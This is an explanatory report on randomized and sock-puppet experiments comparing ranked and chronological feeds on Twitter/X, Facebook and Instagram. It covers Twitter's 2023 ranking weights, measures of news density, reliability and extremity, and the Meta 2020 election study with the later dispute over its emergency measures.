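# Field experiments comparing ranked and chronological social-media feeds: news exposure, reliability and ideological extremity

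## How ranked and chronological feeds work, and how news exposure is measured

A social-media feed is the list of posts that people see when they open Twitter (X since July 2023), Facebook, Instagram or a similar platform. Platforms order the list in two main ways. A ranked feed starts with the posts that an algorithm predicts the user will react to, and it may add out-of-network posts, which come from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, with the newest at the top. In *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), written for a contest on predicting reactions to tweets, Twitter described its ranked feed as sorting posts by their predicted value to the reader. By 2023, Twitter's home page had a tab for each feed, with the ranked feed under "For You", the default, and the chronological feed under "Following".

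About half of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Researchers have therefore run experiments in which real users see either a ranked or a chronological feed, to test whether ranking changes how much news people see, how reliable and how politically extreme the sources are, and whether it affects people's opinions.

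It is hard to predict how a ranked feed will differ from a chronological one. An algorithm that looks for reactions may favour outrage, and it may learn which political side a user is on and show more posts from that side. But a chronological feed can be partisan too. Someone who follows a dozen fiercely partisan outlets gets everything they post, and a ranked feed could dilute this by mixing in strangers' posts. Ranking could also increase the amount of news people see, because breaking stories draw plenty of reactions, or reduce it, because links to articles take readers off the platform. Even a large change in what people see may not change what they think, because they also encounter politics outside the feed.

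### Building a ranked feed

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its ranked feed, but not the trained models or the data behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot run the system to learn why a given post reached a given person, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The code does show the order of the steps the system follows.

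Users posted about 500 million tweets a day. Each time someone opened the feed, the system first selected roughly 1,500 of these as candidates, according to Twitter. For accounts the user followed (in-network), a model estimated how likely the user was to interact with each author, and the system included more posts from authors with higher estimates. To find posts from other accounts (out-of-network), it looked at what the user's contacts and people with similar tastes had recently engaged with. It also sorted accounts into about 145,000 communities of shared interest and picked posts that were popular in the user's own communities. On average, half the posts in the finished feed were in-network and half were out-of-network, though the mix varied by user.

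Next, a neural network with about 48 million parameters estimated the probability that the user would take each of ten actions on each candidate post. *Awesome Twitter Algo* (Brigadir and Boykis, 2023), an annotated guide to the release, lists the actions and the weight Twitter gave each.

| Predicted action | Weight at first release |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Reply to it | 27 |
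| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 11 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

A post's score is the sum of the probabilities, each multiplied by its weight: S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … (for the two conversation actions, only the larger probability counts). Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it adjusted them often. The reply weight soon fell to 13.5, the figure Li and Gao (2026) use to reconstruct the 2023 system in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*.

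Suppose the model gives a friend's joke a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 2% of a reply. With the revised weights, and ignoring the other seven actions, the joke scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.33. A newspaper's link with a 12% chance of a like, 4% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply scores about 0.17. The link is more likely to be liked and reposted, but it scores about half as much because replies have a much larger weight. Negative actions are weighted even more heavily, so a 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.37, more than the joke's whole score.

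None of the ten predictions is about whether a post is true or where it stands politically. According to Brigadir and Boykis, the model's inputs were mostly social signals (who reacts to whom), with only a little information about content. Apart from the effects of separate safety filters, any effect of this ranking on the reliability or slant of news would therefore be a by-product of what people react to.

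The software then adjusted the scores. By default it cut out-of-network posts to 75% of their score, and it marked down repeated posts by one author, so a second post kept 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%, with a floor of 25%. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts that paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. With that boost the newspaper's link would score 0.67 for a follower and rank above the joke. Multiplying a post's score by four does not multiply its audience by four, however. Narayanan stressed that the gain in reach depends on the user and the post, and that only Twitter could have measured it.

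After scoring the posts, the software removed any from accounts the user had blocked or muted. It also removed posts from accounts the user didn't follow, unless someone the user followed had engaged with the post or followed its author. Paid accounts were exempt from this second rule. The remaining posts appeared in the feed in order of score, mixed with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. All these numbers apply to 2023, and X has since changed both the code and the weights.

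### What happened to links

News on Twitter mostly arrives as links to articles on other sites, but clicking through to them is not among the ten actions in the table. The formula therefore gave a post no credit when a reader only opened the linked article and read it. Posts with links had to rank through likes, reposts and replies like any other post, which probably put them at a disadvantage even without a penalty.

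It is less certain whether Twitter also penalised links. The 2023 code contained a filter that removed out-of-network posts linking to "competitor" sites, and Bekavac and Mayer list a companion filter for competitors' accounts. Brigadir and Boykis found no specific reference to the long-rumoured demotion of YouTube links, though they noted that someone could have configured the competitor filter to do this. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) traced the supposed lists of ranking parameters circulating online to search code that only helps to retrieve candidates. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, took the release to suggest that Twitter filtered and demoted external links in general, which is a broader claim than the filter and the weights can support.

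Elon Musk, who had bought the company in October 2022, was blunter. In a post on 7 August 2023, reproduced by Social Media Today, he wrote that the algorithm recommended posts by how long people spent on them, which naturally favoured text and video on X over links to other sites. He repeated the point on 3 October, when Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023) reported his advice to post long-form content instead. The Hill's *Musk says publishers should post content in long form on X* also gave his reason, that people who click away spend less time on X. This does not fit well with the formula from the spring, which hardly considered time apart from the two-minute stay in a conversation. The company may have changed the formula by August, or Musk may have been describing its general drift, but outsiders could not tell which.

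Wagner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s X just made a major reversal by restoring news headlines* that X stopped showing headlines on links in October 2023 and brought them back only around the new year. The change affected both tabs, but if links without headlines drew fewer reactions, only the ranked feed would have pushed them down further.

### The chronological feed

A chronological feed needs no predictions because its contents depend only on whom the user follows and when the user looks. Suppose a user follows 200 friends, who each post once every two days, and one newspaper, which posts a link every twenty minutes. The friends produce 100 posts a day and the newspaper 72, so the newspaper fills about 42% of the feed. If the newspaper stops posting at midnight and the user checks the feed at two in the morning, the top of the screen may show no news.

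Moving a person from one tab to the other therefore changes the order of posts, whether out-of-network posts appear, whether frequent posters' share of the feed is reduced, and whether paying accounts get a boost. An experiment that compares the two tabs measures the combined effect of these changes.

### Counting and rating the news

To study news exposure, researchers need a record of what each person saw. Wang and colleagues wrote a browser extension that logs every post as it scrolls into view. Twitter shortens web addresses to "t.co" links, so the team's software followed each link to its final destination and looked up that site in a list of rated outlets.

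News density is the share of posts a user sees that link to a rated news site. If 20 of 1,000 posts do, the density is 2%. A user who sees 24 such posts out of 2,000 on another feed has seen more news, but at a lower density of 1.2%, so density and the number of links can rank two feeds in opposite order. Neither measure counts a screenshot of an article or a journalist's summary without a link.

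To measure the quality and politics of news, researchers mostly use scores from organisations that rate whole outlets. Wang and colleagues used ratings from Ad Fontes Media, an American company whose list covered 2,796 information sources. It rates each source's slant from −42 (most liberal) to +42 (most conservative) and its reliability from 0 (lowest) to 64 (highest). The *New York Times* has a slant score of −8.13, and the right-wing outlet Newsmax has +21.17. Source reliability in an experiment is the outlet's reliability score, applied to every link to that outlet.

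Source extremity is the absolute value of an outlet's slant, or its distance from the centre, so the *Times* counts as 8.13 and Newsmax as 21.17. Averaging the raw slants would hide extremity because opposite slants cancel out. A user who sees one link at −21 and another at +21 has an average slant of zero, which looks moderate, but an average extremity of 21.

Ideological congruence is the degree to which an outlet's slant matches the user's own politics. Wang and colleagues scored users from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative) and multiplied that number by the outlet's slant. For an extremely liberal user, a *Times* link scores −3 × −8.13 = 24.39, a strong match. For a slightly conservative user, the same link scores 1 × −8.13 = −8.13, a mild mismatch. For a user at exactly zero, every link scores zero. For a user at +2, a Newsmax link scores 42.34, while a link to an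 outlet at +8.13 scores only 16.26, though both outlets are on the user's side. Congruence on this measure therefore rises with extremity as well as with agreement, so the results for congruence and extremity are not independent.

Other researchers use NewsGuard, a company whose staff score news sites out of 100 for their journalistic practices, or Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets' factual reporting from "Very Low" to "Very High". Li and Gao used Media Bias/Fact Check to separate low-credibility from high-credibility sites, and cite earlier work in which its grades agreed closely with those of other experts and ordinary readers. All these services rate outlets, not articles, so a poorly reported story in a highly rated newspaper still gets the newspaper's score.

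### Reading the experiments

Field experiments assign feeds at random because comparing people who already use different feeds would be misleading. Journalists, for example, may prefer the chronological feed, and they would see more news on any feed. If 300 of 1,000 participants are journalists, assigning each person by coin toss puts about 150 in each group. Random assignment balances unmeasured traits in the same way.

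In a crossover design, every participant uses both feeds, in random order. Suppose one woman sees 40 news links in her chronological week and 15 in her ranked week. The difference of 25 compares her with herself, so her general interest in news doesn't explain it. The order has to be random because a big story might break in the second week, which would raise the count for only one feed if everyone used the feeds in the same order. The design works best for outcomes that change immediately, such as the contents of a feed, because an opinion formed in the first week could last into the second.

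People do not always stay on the feed they were assigned. An intention-to-treat effect compares everyone by assigned group, whichever feed they actually used. If switching to the chronological feed cuts daily use by 10 minutes, but 20 of the 100 people assigned to switch never do, the intention-to-treat effect is an average cut of 8 minutes, assuming everyone in the other group keeps the ranked feed. This understates the effect on people who switched. Dropping the 20 from the analysis would undo the randomisation, because people who ignore instructions may differ from those who follow them.

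Surveys measure attitudes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If ratings of a political party on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20, a 2-point shift is an effect of 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Every estimate also depends partly on chance in who landed in which group. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. It is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An estimated effect of 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.04 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero. With a standard error of 0.08, the interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.26. Researchers would call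 that result "not significant" because the interval includes zero, but the result is as compatible with an effect of 0.2 SD as with no effect.

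## 2016–2022: Twitter's control group and tests with automated accounts

Twitter's staff could run a randomized comparison of the two feeds years before outsiders could. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, amid protests under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed for comparison. For years it said little about the results. It insisted to Slate for *Twitter's New Order* (2017) that the algorithm was working, but declined to share its precise effect on key metrics.

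The main study of politics to use the control group was *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), published in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. Most of the team worked at Twitter. They compared the control group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random group four times as large that had the ranked feed. People in the larger group could switch to newest-first in Twitter's phone apps, although the setting reverted after a period of inactivity. The team still counted those who switched as ranked-feed users, so this is an intention-to-treat comparison. Algorithms still personalised the control group's search results, trends and notifications.

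### The amplification ratio

The team worked from Twitter's logs, which counted a post as seen once at least half of it had been on screen for half a second. For any set of posts, such as those by one party's legislators, they counted how many people in each group saw at least one of the posts on a given day. They then calculated:

Amplification = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

R is the number of people reached in the ranked group and C the number in the chronological group. Multiplying by four corrects for the difference in group size, and the added constants prevent division by zero. If a party's posts reach 12,000 people in the ranked group and 2,000 in the chronological group, the ratio is 12,001 / 8,004, or about 1.5. The amplification is therefore about 50%, meaning a person with the ranked feed was about 50% more likely to see something from the party. A value of 0% means equal reach,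 and 200% means three times the reach.

Amplification measures reach, so someone who sees twenty of a party's posts in a day counts the same as someone who sees one. The formula also does not adjust for time spent on Twitter. If ranking keeps people scrolling for longer, they have more chances to see posts from any party, and every party's amplification can rise at once.

The logs contain no information about opinions, and the team did not survey users or separate left-wing readers from right-wing ones. Posts from a party with an amplification of 50% appeared on more people's screens, but those people may have ignored them, agreed with them or found them infuriating.

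### Parties and politicians in seven countries

Huszár and colleagues applied the ratio to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They included replies and reposts with added comments but not plain reposts, and counted only readers in the legislator's own country.

Every party reached more people on the ranked feed, and some reached more than three times as many. One likely reason is that the ranked feed added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, such as posts liked by someone the user did follow.

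The team then compared the largest mainstream party of the left with its counterpart on the right. The party on the right had higher amplification in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Leaving out ministers and leading opposition figures in those two countries made little difference. Being in government did not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada.

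Amplification of individual politicians ranged from below zero to 400%, but the team found no significant link between a politician's amplification and party. Parties as a whole can still differ because their legislators' audiences can overlap to different degrees. Suppose a party has two legislators who each reach a different 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 people each on the ranked feed, after correcting for group size. Each has an amplification of 100%. If their ranked audiences don't overlap, the party's reach also doubles, from 200 to 400. If ranking shows both legislators to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero. The right's advantage may therefore partly reflect how ranking spread its legislators' posts across different readers.

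Huszár and colleagues also found that ranking generally amplified parties at the political extremes less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that it favours extremists. The parties they looked at included Vox in Spain, Alternative for Germany and Die Linke in Germany, and National Rally and La France Insoumise in France.

### News outlets in the United States

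To study news, the team collected about 100 million posts that linked to articles, regardless of who shared them, and left out articles on subjects such as sport and recipes. They grouped the outlets by political slant in two ways, using ratings from Ad Fontes Media and from AllSides, both American companies that sort outlets from left to right.

Under the AllSides ratings, ranking increased the reach of partisan outlets more than that of centrist ones, and outlets on the right gained slightly more than those on the left, whose amplification was 12%. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, amplification was relatively low for the most left-wing outlets (10.5%) and for neutral ones. The two companies disagree most about the left. AllSides rated the news pages of the *New York Times* as leaning left, for example, while Ad Fontes rated them neutral. Fox News and the *New York Post* gained more than similarly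 rated outlets, but Breitbart, which both companies placed furthest to the right, gained less.

These results gave some reason to expect more extreme news sources in ranked feeds, although the differences were much smaller than those between parties. The results are compatible with the finding on extremist parties, because an outlet can consistently favour a mainstream party. The study did not cover the reliability of news. The team wrote hypotheses about misinformation in 2019, but in June 2020 it prioritised politics, where it had better outside data.

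### What remained unexplained

Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the right had an advantage. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, which could lead an algorithm trained on reactions to treat them differently, but they did not test this. When Twitter announced the findings, it said that it had identified what was happening but that finding out why was much harder. It offered other researchers aggregated data on request, but not the raw records.

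The control group was also an imperfect baseline. Its members followed people who had the ranked feed, and when those people reposted something the algorithm had shown them, it appeared in the control group's feeds. The researchers expected this to shrink the differences between the groups, so they thought their figures probably understated the effect of ranking. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve the algorithm, so the ranked feed kept changing.

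Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, later objected to pooling all readers. They simulated feeds for 6,363 French Twitter accounts, using a model trained on volunteers' likes and reposts. Across all users, ranking favoured the right, and posts by far-right members of parliament appeared about 70% more often than in chronological order. Far-left users, however, saw 42% more posts from Communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party, so the algorithm was mostly showing people politicians they already agreed with. The simulation shows that an algorithm that favours each user's own side can produce an overall advantage for the right, but it cannot show that this happened on Twitter, because it lacked out-of-network posts and Twitter's actual model.

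*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* later adapted the ratio to individual readers. For each volunteer, it compared how often posts from one group of followed accounts appeared on screen with how often posts from all followed accounts did.

### Automated accounts

Researchers outside Twitter could not assign people to feeds, so some built automated accounts, often called sock puppets, that logged in and recorded what appeared. For *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) randomly sampled about 9,000 public accounts that followed members of the US Congress, and sorted these accounts into four left-leaning and four right-leaning communities based on whom they followed. In each community, they picked the user whose follow list most resembled the others' and created an automated account that followed nearly all the same people.

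From 10 April to 11 May 2020, a program opened the eight accounts at 9 am and 9 pm each day and saved the first 50 posts of both feeds. Because it saved both feeds from each account at almost the same time, neither the account's follow list nor the day's news can explain the differences between them.

| Average across the eight accounts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a link to another site | 51% | 18% |
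| Posts with text only | 15% | 36% |
| Different accounts seen over the month | 663 | 1,169 |
| Share of posts from the ten most frequent accounts | 52% | 24% |
| Share of links going to the ten most frequent sites | 64% | 56% |

For all eight accounts, a smaller share of posts had external links in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. About half the links in each feed went to news and information sites, so posts with news links made up roughly a quarter of the chronological feed and about 9% of the ranked feed. Out-of-network posts made up 55% of the ranked feed, and only 12% of them had an external link. Bandy and Diakopoulos could not tell whether posts with links drew fewer reactions or the system had learned to show them less often.

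This can be consistent with Twitter's own finding, from an overlapping period, that ranking increased the reach of news outlets, because reach can rise while the number of links falls. For example, if 1,000 people used each feed, 500 people on the chronological feed might see 20 news links each (10,000 in all), while 560 on the ranked feed might see seven each (3,920 in all). The ranked feed would then have 12% more reach but 61% fewer links.

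The greater variety of accounts in the ranked feeds mainly reflected less dominance by frequent posters. CNN supplied 10% of one account's chronological feed and 3% of its ranked feed. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) found that ranking made exposure to the accounts a user follows more unequal, while Bandy and Diakopoulos also counted the many strangers whose posts Twitter added. Both findings can be true, because a ranked feed can concentrate on a few followed accounts and still contain more accounts overall.

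Bartley and colleagues also used four pairs of automated accounts, with one account in each pair on the ranked feed and the other on the chronological feed. Each account followed 55 to 59 others, drawn at random from a list of popular pro-science and anti-science accounts. The automated accounts logged in several times a day for about three weeks in spring 2020 and, according to Bartley's summary of *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, scrolled through about 30 posts each time. Posts in the ranked feed were older and had more likes than those in the chronological feed. The study did not measure news, but it supported the idea that Twitter relied heavily on general popularity when choosing posts for an account with no history.

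### Partisan and low-quality sources

Bandy and Diakopoulos found signs that ranking increased partisan separation. They called an account bipartisan if it was popular in both left-leaning and right-leaning communities, or if it appeared in the feeds of at least one left-leaning and one right-leaning automated account. Bipartisan accounts supplied 31% of posts in the chronological feed and 18% in the ranked feed, and their share was lower in the ranked feed for seven of the eight automated accounts.

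This is weak evidence of political sorting. Any little-known account that appeared only to the left-leaning automated accounts was classified as "niche left", whatever it posted about. One example is BroadwayWorld, which covers theatre. A ranked feed that adds posts from thousands of little-known accounts will score as more partisan on this measure even if the posts have nothing to do with politics. When Bandy and Diakopoulos looked at the audiences of the linked news sites, they found no similar shift.

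A second 2021 paper by the same researchers, *Curating Quality?*, examined news quality. According to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), it found that news appeared less often in the ranked feed, but that major news brands and junk news sites both received a larger share of exposure there.

Duskin and colleagues tested Twitter's feeds with 20 automated accounts from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the US midterm elections and just after Elon Musk bought the company. Each account began by following one Senate candidate, then followed a dozen more accounts a day, chosen either from Twitter's suggestions or from users reposted by accounts it already followed. The team analysed 18 of the accounts because Twitter's restrictions left gaps in the data for the other two. Overall, about 21% of posts in the chronological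 feeds had an external link, compared with under 4% in the ranked feeds. The team checked the links against a list of sites with poor records on accuracy.

| Politics of the accounts followed | Low-quality links as a share of all posts (chronological → ranked) | Low-quality links as a share of all links (chronological → ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.7% → 0.1% | 3.8% → 9.0% |
| Neutral | 2.5% → 1.3% | 11.0% → 20.0% |
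| Right-leaning | 5.8% → 0.7% | 31.5% → 29.3% |

Ranking reduced the number of low-quality links for every group because it removed most links overall. Among the links that remained, the low-quality share about doubled for the left-leaning and neutral accounts, while the small change for right-leaning accounts was not significant. The ranked-feed share for left-leaning accounts is imprecise because it is based on only 14 low-quality links out of 157.

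Because counting links also misses false claims that people make in their own words, Duskin and colleagues looked for posts about 135 false, misleading or unconfirmed election rumours. At least one such post appeared in 28% of right-leaning accounts' sessions on the ranked feed and 14% on the chronological feed. Ranking had a smaller effect than whom an account followed, since such posts appeared in under 3% of left-leaning accounts' sessions on either feed.

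### Why automated accounts may see a different feed

The automated accounts in these three studies never liked, replied to or clicked on anything. The ranking models therefore had no past reactions to learn from, and the system had to rely on whom the accounts followed and what was popular with other users. So Bandy and Diakopoulos described their study as a test of the algorithm "out of the box".

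The drop from 51% to 18%, measured with automated accounts, could be too large or too small for real users, because the system also responds to how people use their feeds. A woman who likes and replies to her local newspaper's posts every morning may see far more news than an automated account that follows the same accounts but never likes or replies to posts. Someone who follows the paper but always scrolls past it may see less. The automated accounts cannot show which kind of person is more common.

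Duskin and colleagues kept their accounts passive to isolate the effect of the follow list and to avoid helping to spread misleading posts during an election. They also pointed out that passivity is common, since the least active three quarters of US users typically post nothing in a month. But people who never post may still like posts and open conversations, and the algorithm can learn from that. Bartley's team later ran about 30 accounts for ten months and gave them an artificial history by programming them to like posts either at random or with a preference for one side of the science debate.

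The difference in post age between the two feeds also depends on how many accounts a user follows. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts saw posts with a median age of 2.8 hours in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours in the ranked feed. With a realistic mix of follow lists, many of them much longer, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. A test with short follow lists, like that of Bartley and colleagues, would therefore understate how much older the posts in a ranked feed are. Some recommender systems might also be able to detect sock puppets and treat them differently, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), and Twitter asked one of Bandy and Diakopoulos's accounts for verification partway through their study.

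### Expectations at the start of 2023

Researchers who wanted to test real users in 2023 had the earlier papers but not yet the results from the midterms. The best-supported prediction was that a ranked feed would contain less news, since links had become scarcer for every one of Bandy and Diakopoulos's accounts. The evidence that the news would be more partisan was weaker. Twitter's data showed a modest advantage for partisan outlets, and a rise in "niche" accounts might have had little to do with politics. The prediction of less reliable news rested mainly on the larger share that junk sites had received in 2020.

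Wang and colleagues tested real users in late 2023. In line with popular worries about filter bubbles, they expected the ranked feed to contain more extreme political content that matched each user's beliefs, but they found the opposite, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Balancing Quantity and Quality*.

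## Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

An experiment on Facebook and Instagram in late 2020 combined random assignment with records of what people saw and surveys of what they thought. Twitter's staff had randomized users without surveying them, and studies that used automated accounts could not measure opinions. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the results in *Science*. The experiment came out of a partnership between Meta, which owns both platforms, and 17 academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University.

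About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, where the study's lead author, Andrew Guess, works. The team recruited them in August 2020 with invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform had a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual ranked one. Election day, 3 November, fell near the middle of this period. The team invited participants to complete five surveys, share their activity on the platform and let researchers track their internet use elsewhere.

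The participants were volunteers, and probably keener users than most. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers therefore weighted participants by traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active, giving more weight to kinds of people who were scarce among the volunteers. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the researchers did not measure, such as willingness to be watched.

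### What changed in the feeds

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of the freed time on competing platforms. Iyer reports that, over the whole study, they spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok (a 36% increase) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (20%).

The content they saw also changed. The first two figures in the table come from Kelly's Verge article, *Chronological feeds won't fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*, and the rest come from Iyer.

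| Content seen on Facebook | Chronological feed compared with ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Political content | 15.2% more |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 68.8% more |
| Uncivil content | Almost half as much |
| Share from politically like-minded sources | 48.1%, against 53.7% |
| Share from sources on the other side | 18.7%, against 20.7% |

Political and untrustworthy content increased on Instagram too. Untrustworthy content there rose by about 20%, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of research on feed design.

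The 68.8% increase is relative and starts from a small base. If 2% of the posts in someone's ranked feed came from untrustworthy sources, the share on the chronological feed would be about 3.4%. If that person also scrolled less, seeing 700 posts a week instead of 1,000, the number of posts from untrustworthy sources would rise only from 20 to about 24.

"Political content" is broader than news because it includes friends' own remarks about politics. Links to political news made up only 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook around the election. The 15.2% increase therefore does not measure how much of the feed was news, although it is consistent with the results from Twitter, where automated accounts were shown fewer links in ranked feeds.

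People saw about 2.6 posts from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups that shared their politics) for every post from the other side, on both the ranked feed (53.7% and 20.7% of posts) and the chronological feed (48.1% and 18.7%). Ranking reduced the share of the remaining posts, which came mostly from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences, to about 26%, compared with 33% on the chronological feed. These shares cover all of a source's posts, whether or not they were political, and do not show how extreme any source was.

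### Why the chronological feed had more untrustworthy content

Outside fact-checkers worked with Meta to identify false posts, and software applied their verdicts to matching copies. The ranking algorithm also pushed down posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explained. A chronological feed doesn't demote these sources, so their new posts appear near the top even if they have a long record of false claims.

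Without this demotion, ranking might well have increased the share of low-quality content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that Facebook found in a 2019 internal analysis that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be scored as low quality by its own system. The review lists the Meta experiment as one of only two studies in which the chronological feed had the larger share of low-quality content. The other used Twitter's control group, whose members saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts a day than people with the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Meta's full ranking system, in which engagement predictions and demotions had opposing effects, so their result does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

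The fall in uncivil content fits this account. In 2020 Facebook's ranked feed still placed political posts higher if they were likely to attract comments and shares, a practice the company ended in 2021. Quarrels attract comments, so this ranking may well have favoured uncivil posts, and fact-checking would not have demoted them for incivility.

The definition of "untrustworthy" probably also made the ranked feed look better. Guess and colleagues applied the label to any source with at least two reports for misinformation, and Meta also demoted repeat offenders. The study therefore largely tested the ranked feed on sources that Meta had already identified. False posts that the fact-checkers missed counted as trustworthy on either feed.

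Many misleading posts may have gone unflagged. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, pointed out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that Meta's partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. He also cited an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the flagged content. The experiment cannot show whether ranking increased or reduced exposure to unflagged misleading posts.

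### No measurable change in opinions

On both platforms, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, in how far apart their views were on issues such as immigration, or in their knowledge of the election and recent news. They also did not differ significantly in their trust in the media and political institutions, their belief that the election was legitimate, or whether they voted. The team had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, but also to leave people less informed and less active in politics.

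An estimate near zero is informative only if the study could have detected a modest effect. As a rough guide, if 23,000 people split evenly into two groups and each counted equally, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between the groups would extend about 0.026 SD on either side of the estimate. Weighting and uneven groups make the interval wider. Even if it were three times as wide, an estimate near zero would exclude an effect of 0.1 SD, but the study could easily miss an effect of 0.02 SD.

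In another experiment from the partnership, researchers paid people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062). The researchers did not treat this as significant because they had tested many outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance. For Instagram, the estimated reduction was 0.030 SD, with an interval from a reduction of 0.064 to an increase of 0.003. On both platforms, the intervals for turnout excluded changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points. If leaving a platform changed polarization and turnout so little, reordering its feed would probably not change them much over a similar period.

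In the same experiment, people who left Facebook became worse at recognising recent news events, by 0.098 SD. People with a chronological feed spend less time on the platform, so they might miss some news in the same way, but they also see more political content per minute. A null result for knowledge could therefore reflect two opposing effects.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, from the same partnership, tested a different change, cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and described their estimates as precise.

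Several things could explain why feeds changed but opinions did not. Three months may be too short, particularly in a presidential campaign, when people also hear about politics from television, family and friends. Ranking could still affect participants indirectly through what their friends shared, as with Twitter's control group. Participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and Gauthier and colleagues later found on X that a ranked feed can continue to influence people after they stop using it, through the accounts they follow. Stroud and Tucker said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, but that they did not know why.

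### The dispute over emergency measures

In September 2024, *Science* published a letter arguing that the ranked feed in the experiment had not been Facebook's normal one. Around the 2020 election, Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Some of these measures made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Platformer had mentioned them in 2023, but Guess and colleagues had not reported them in their paper.

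Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues wrote the letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They had no access to the experiment's records, so they used a dataset that Meta had given researchers, with view counts for links shared at least 100 times on Facebook. They covered more than a thousand news sources over the year around the experiment. They counted a source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting "mixed", "low" or "very low".

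From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year. Results were similar using NewsGuard's ratings. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported that Facebook returned to its earlier algorithm in March 2021, which matches the end of this period.

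Bagchi and colleagues compared this with the gap in the experiment, where the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one (equivalently, 68.8% higher on the chronological feed). They concluded that a considerable part of the gap might be due to the temporary measures. The abstract of the published version of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* is firmer, and describes the letter as demonstrating that the measures reduced misinformation in the experiment's control group.

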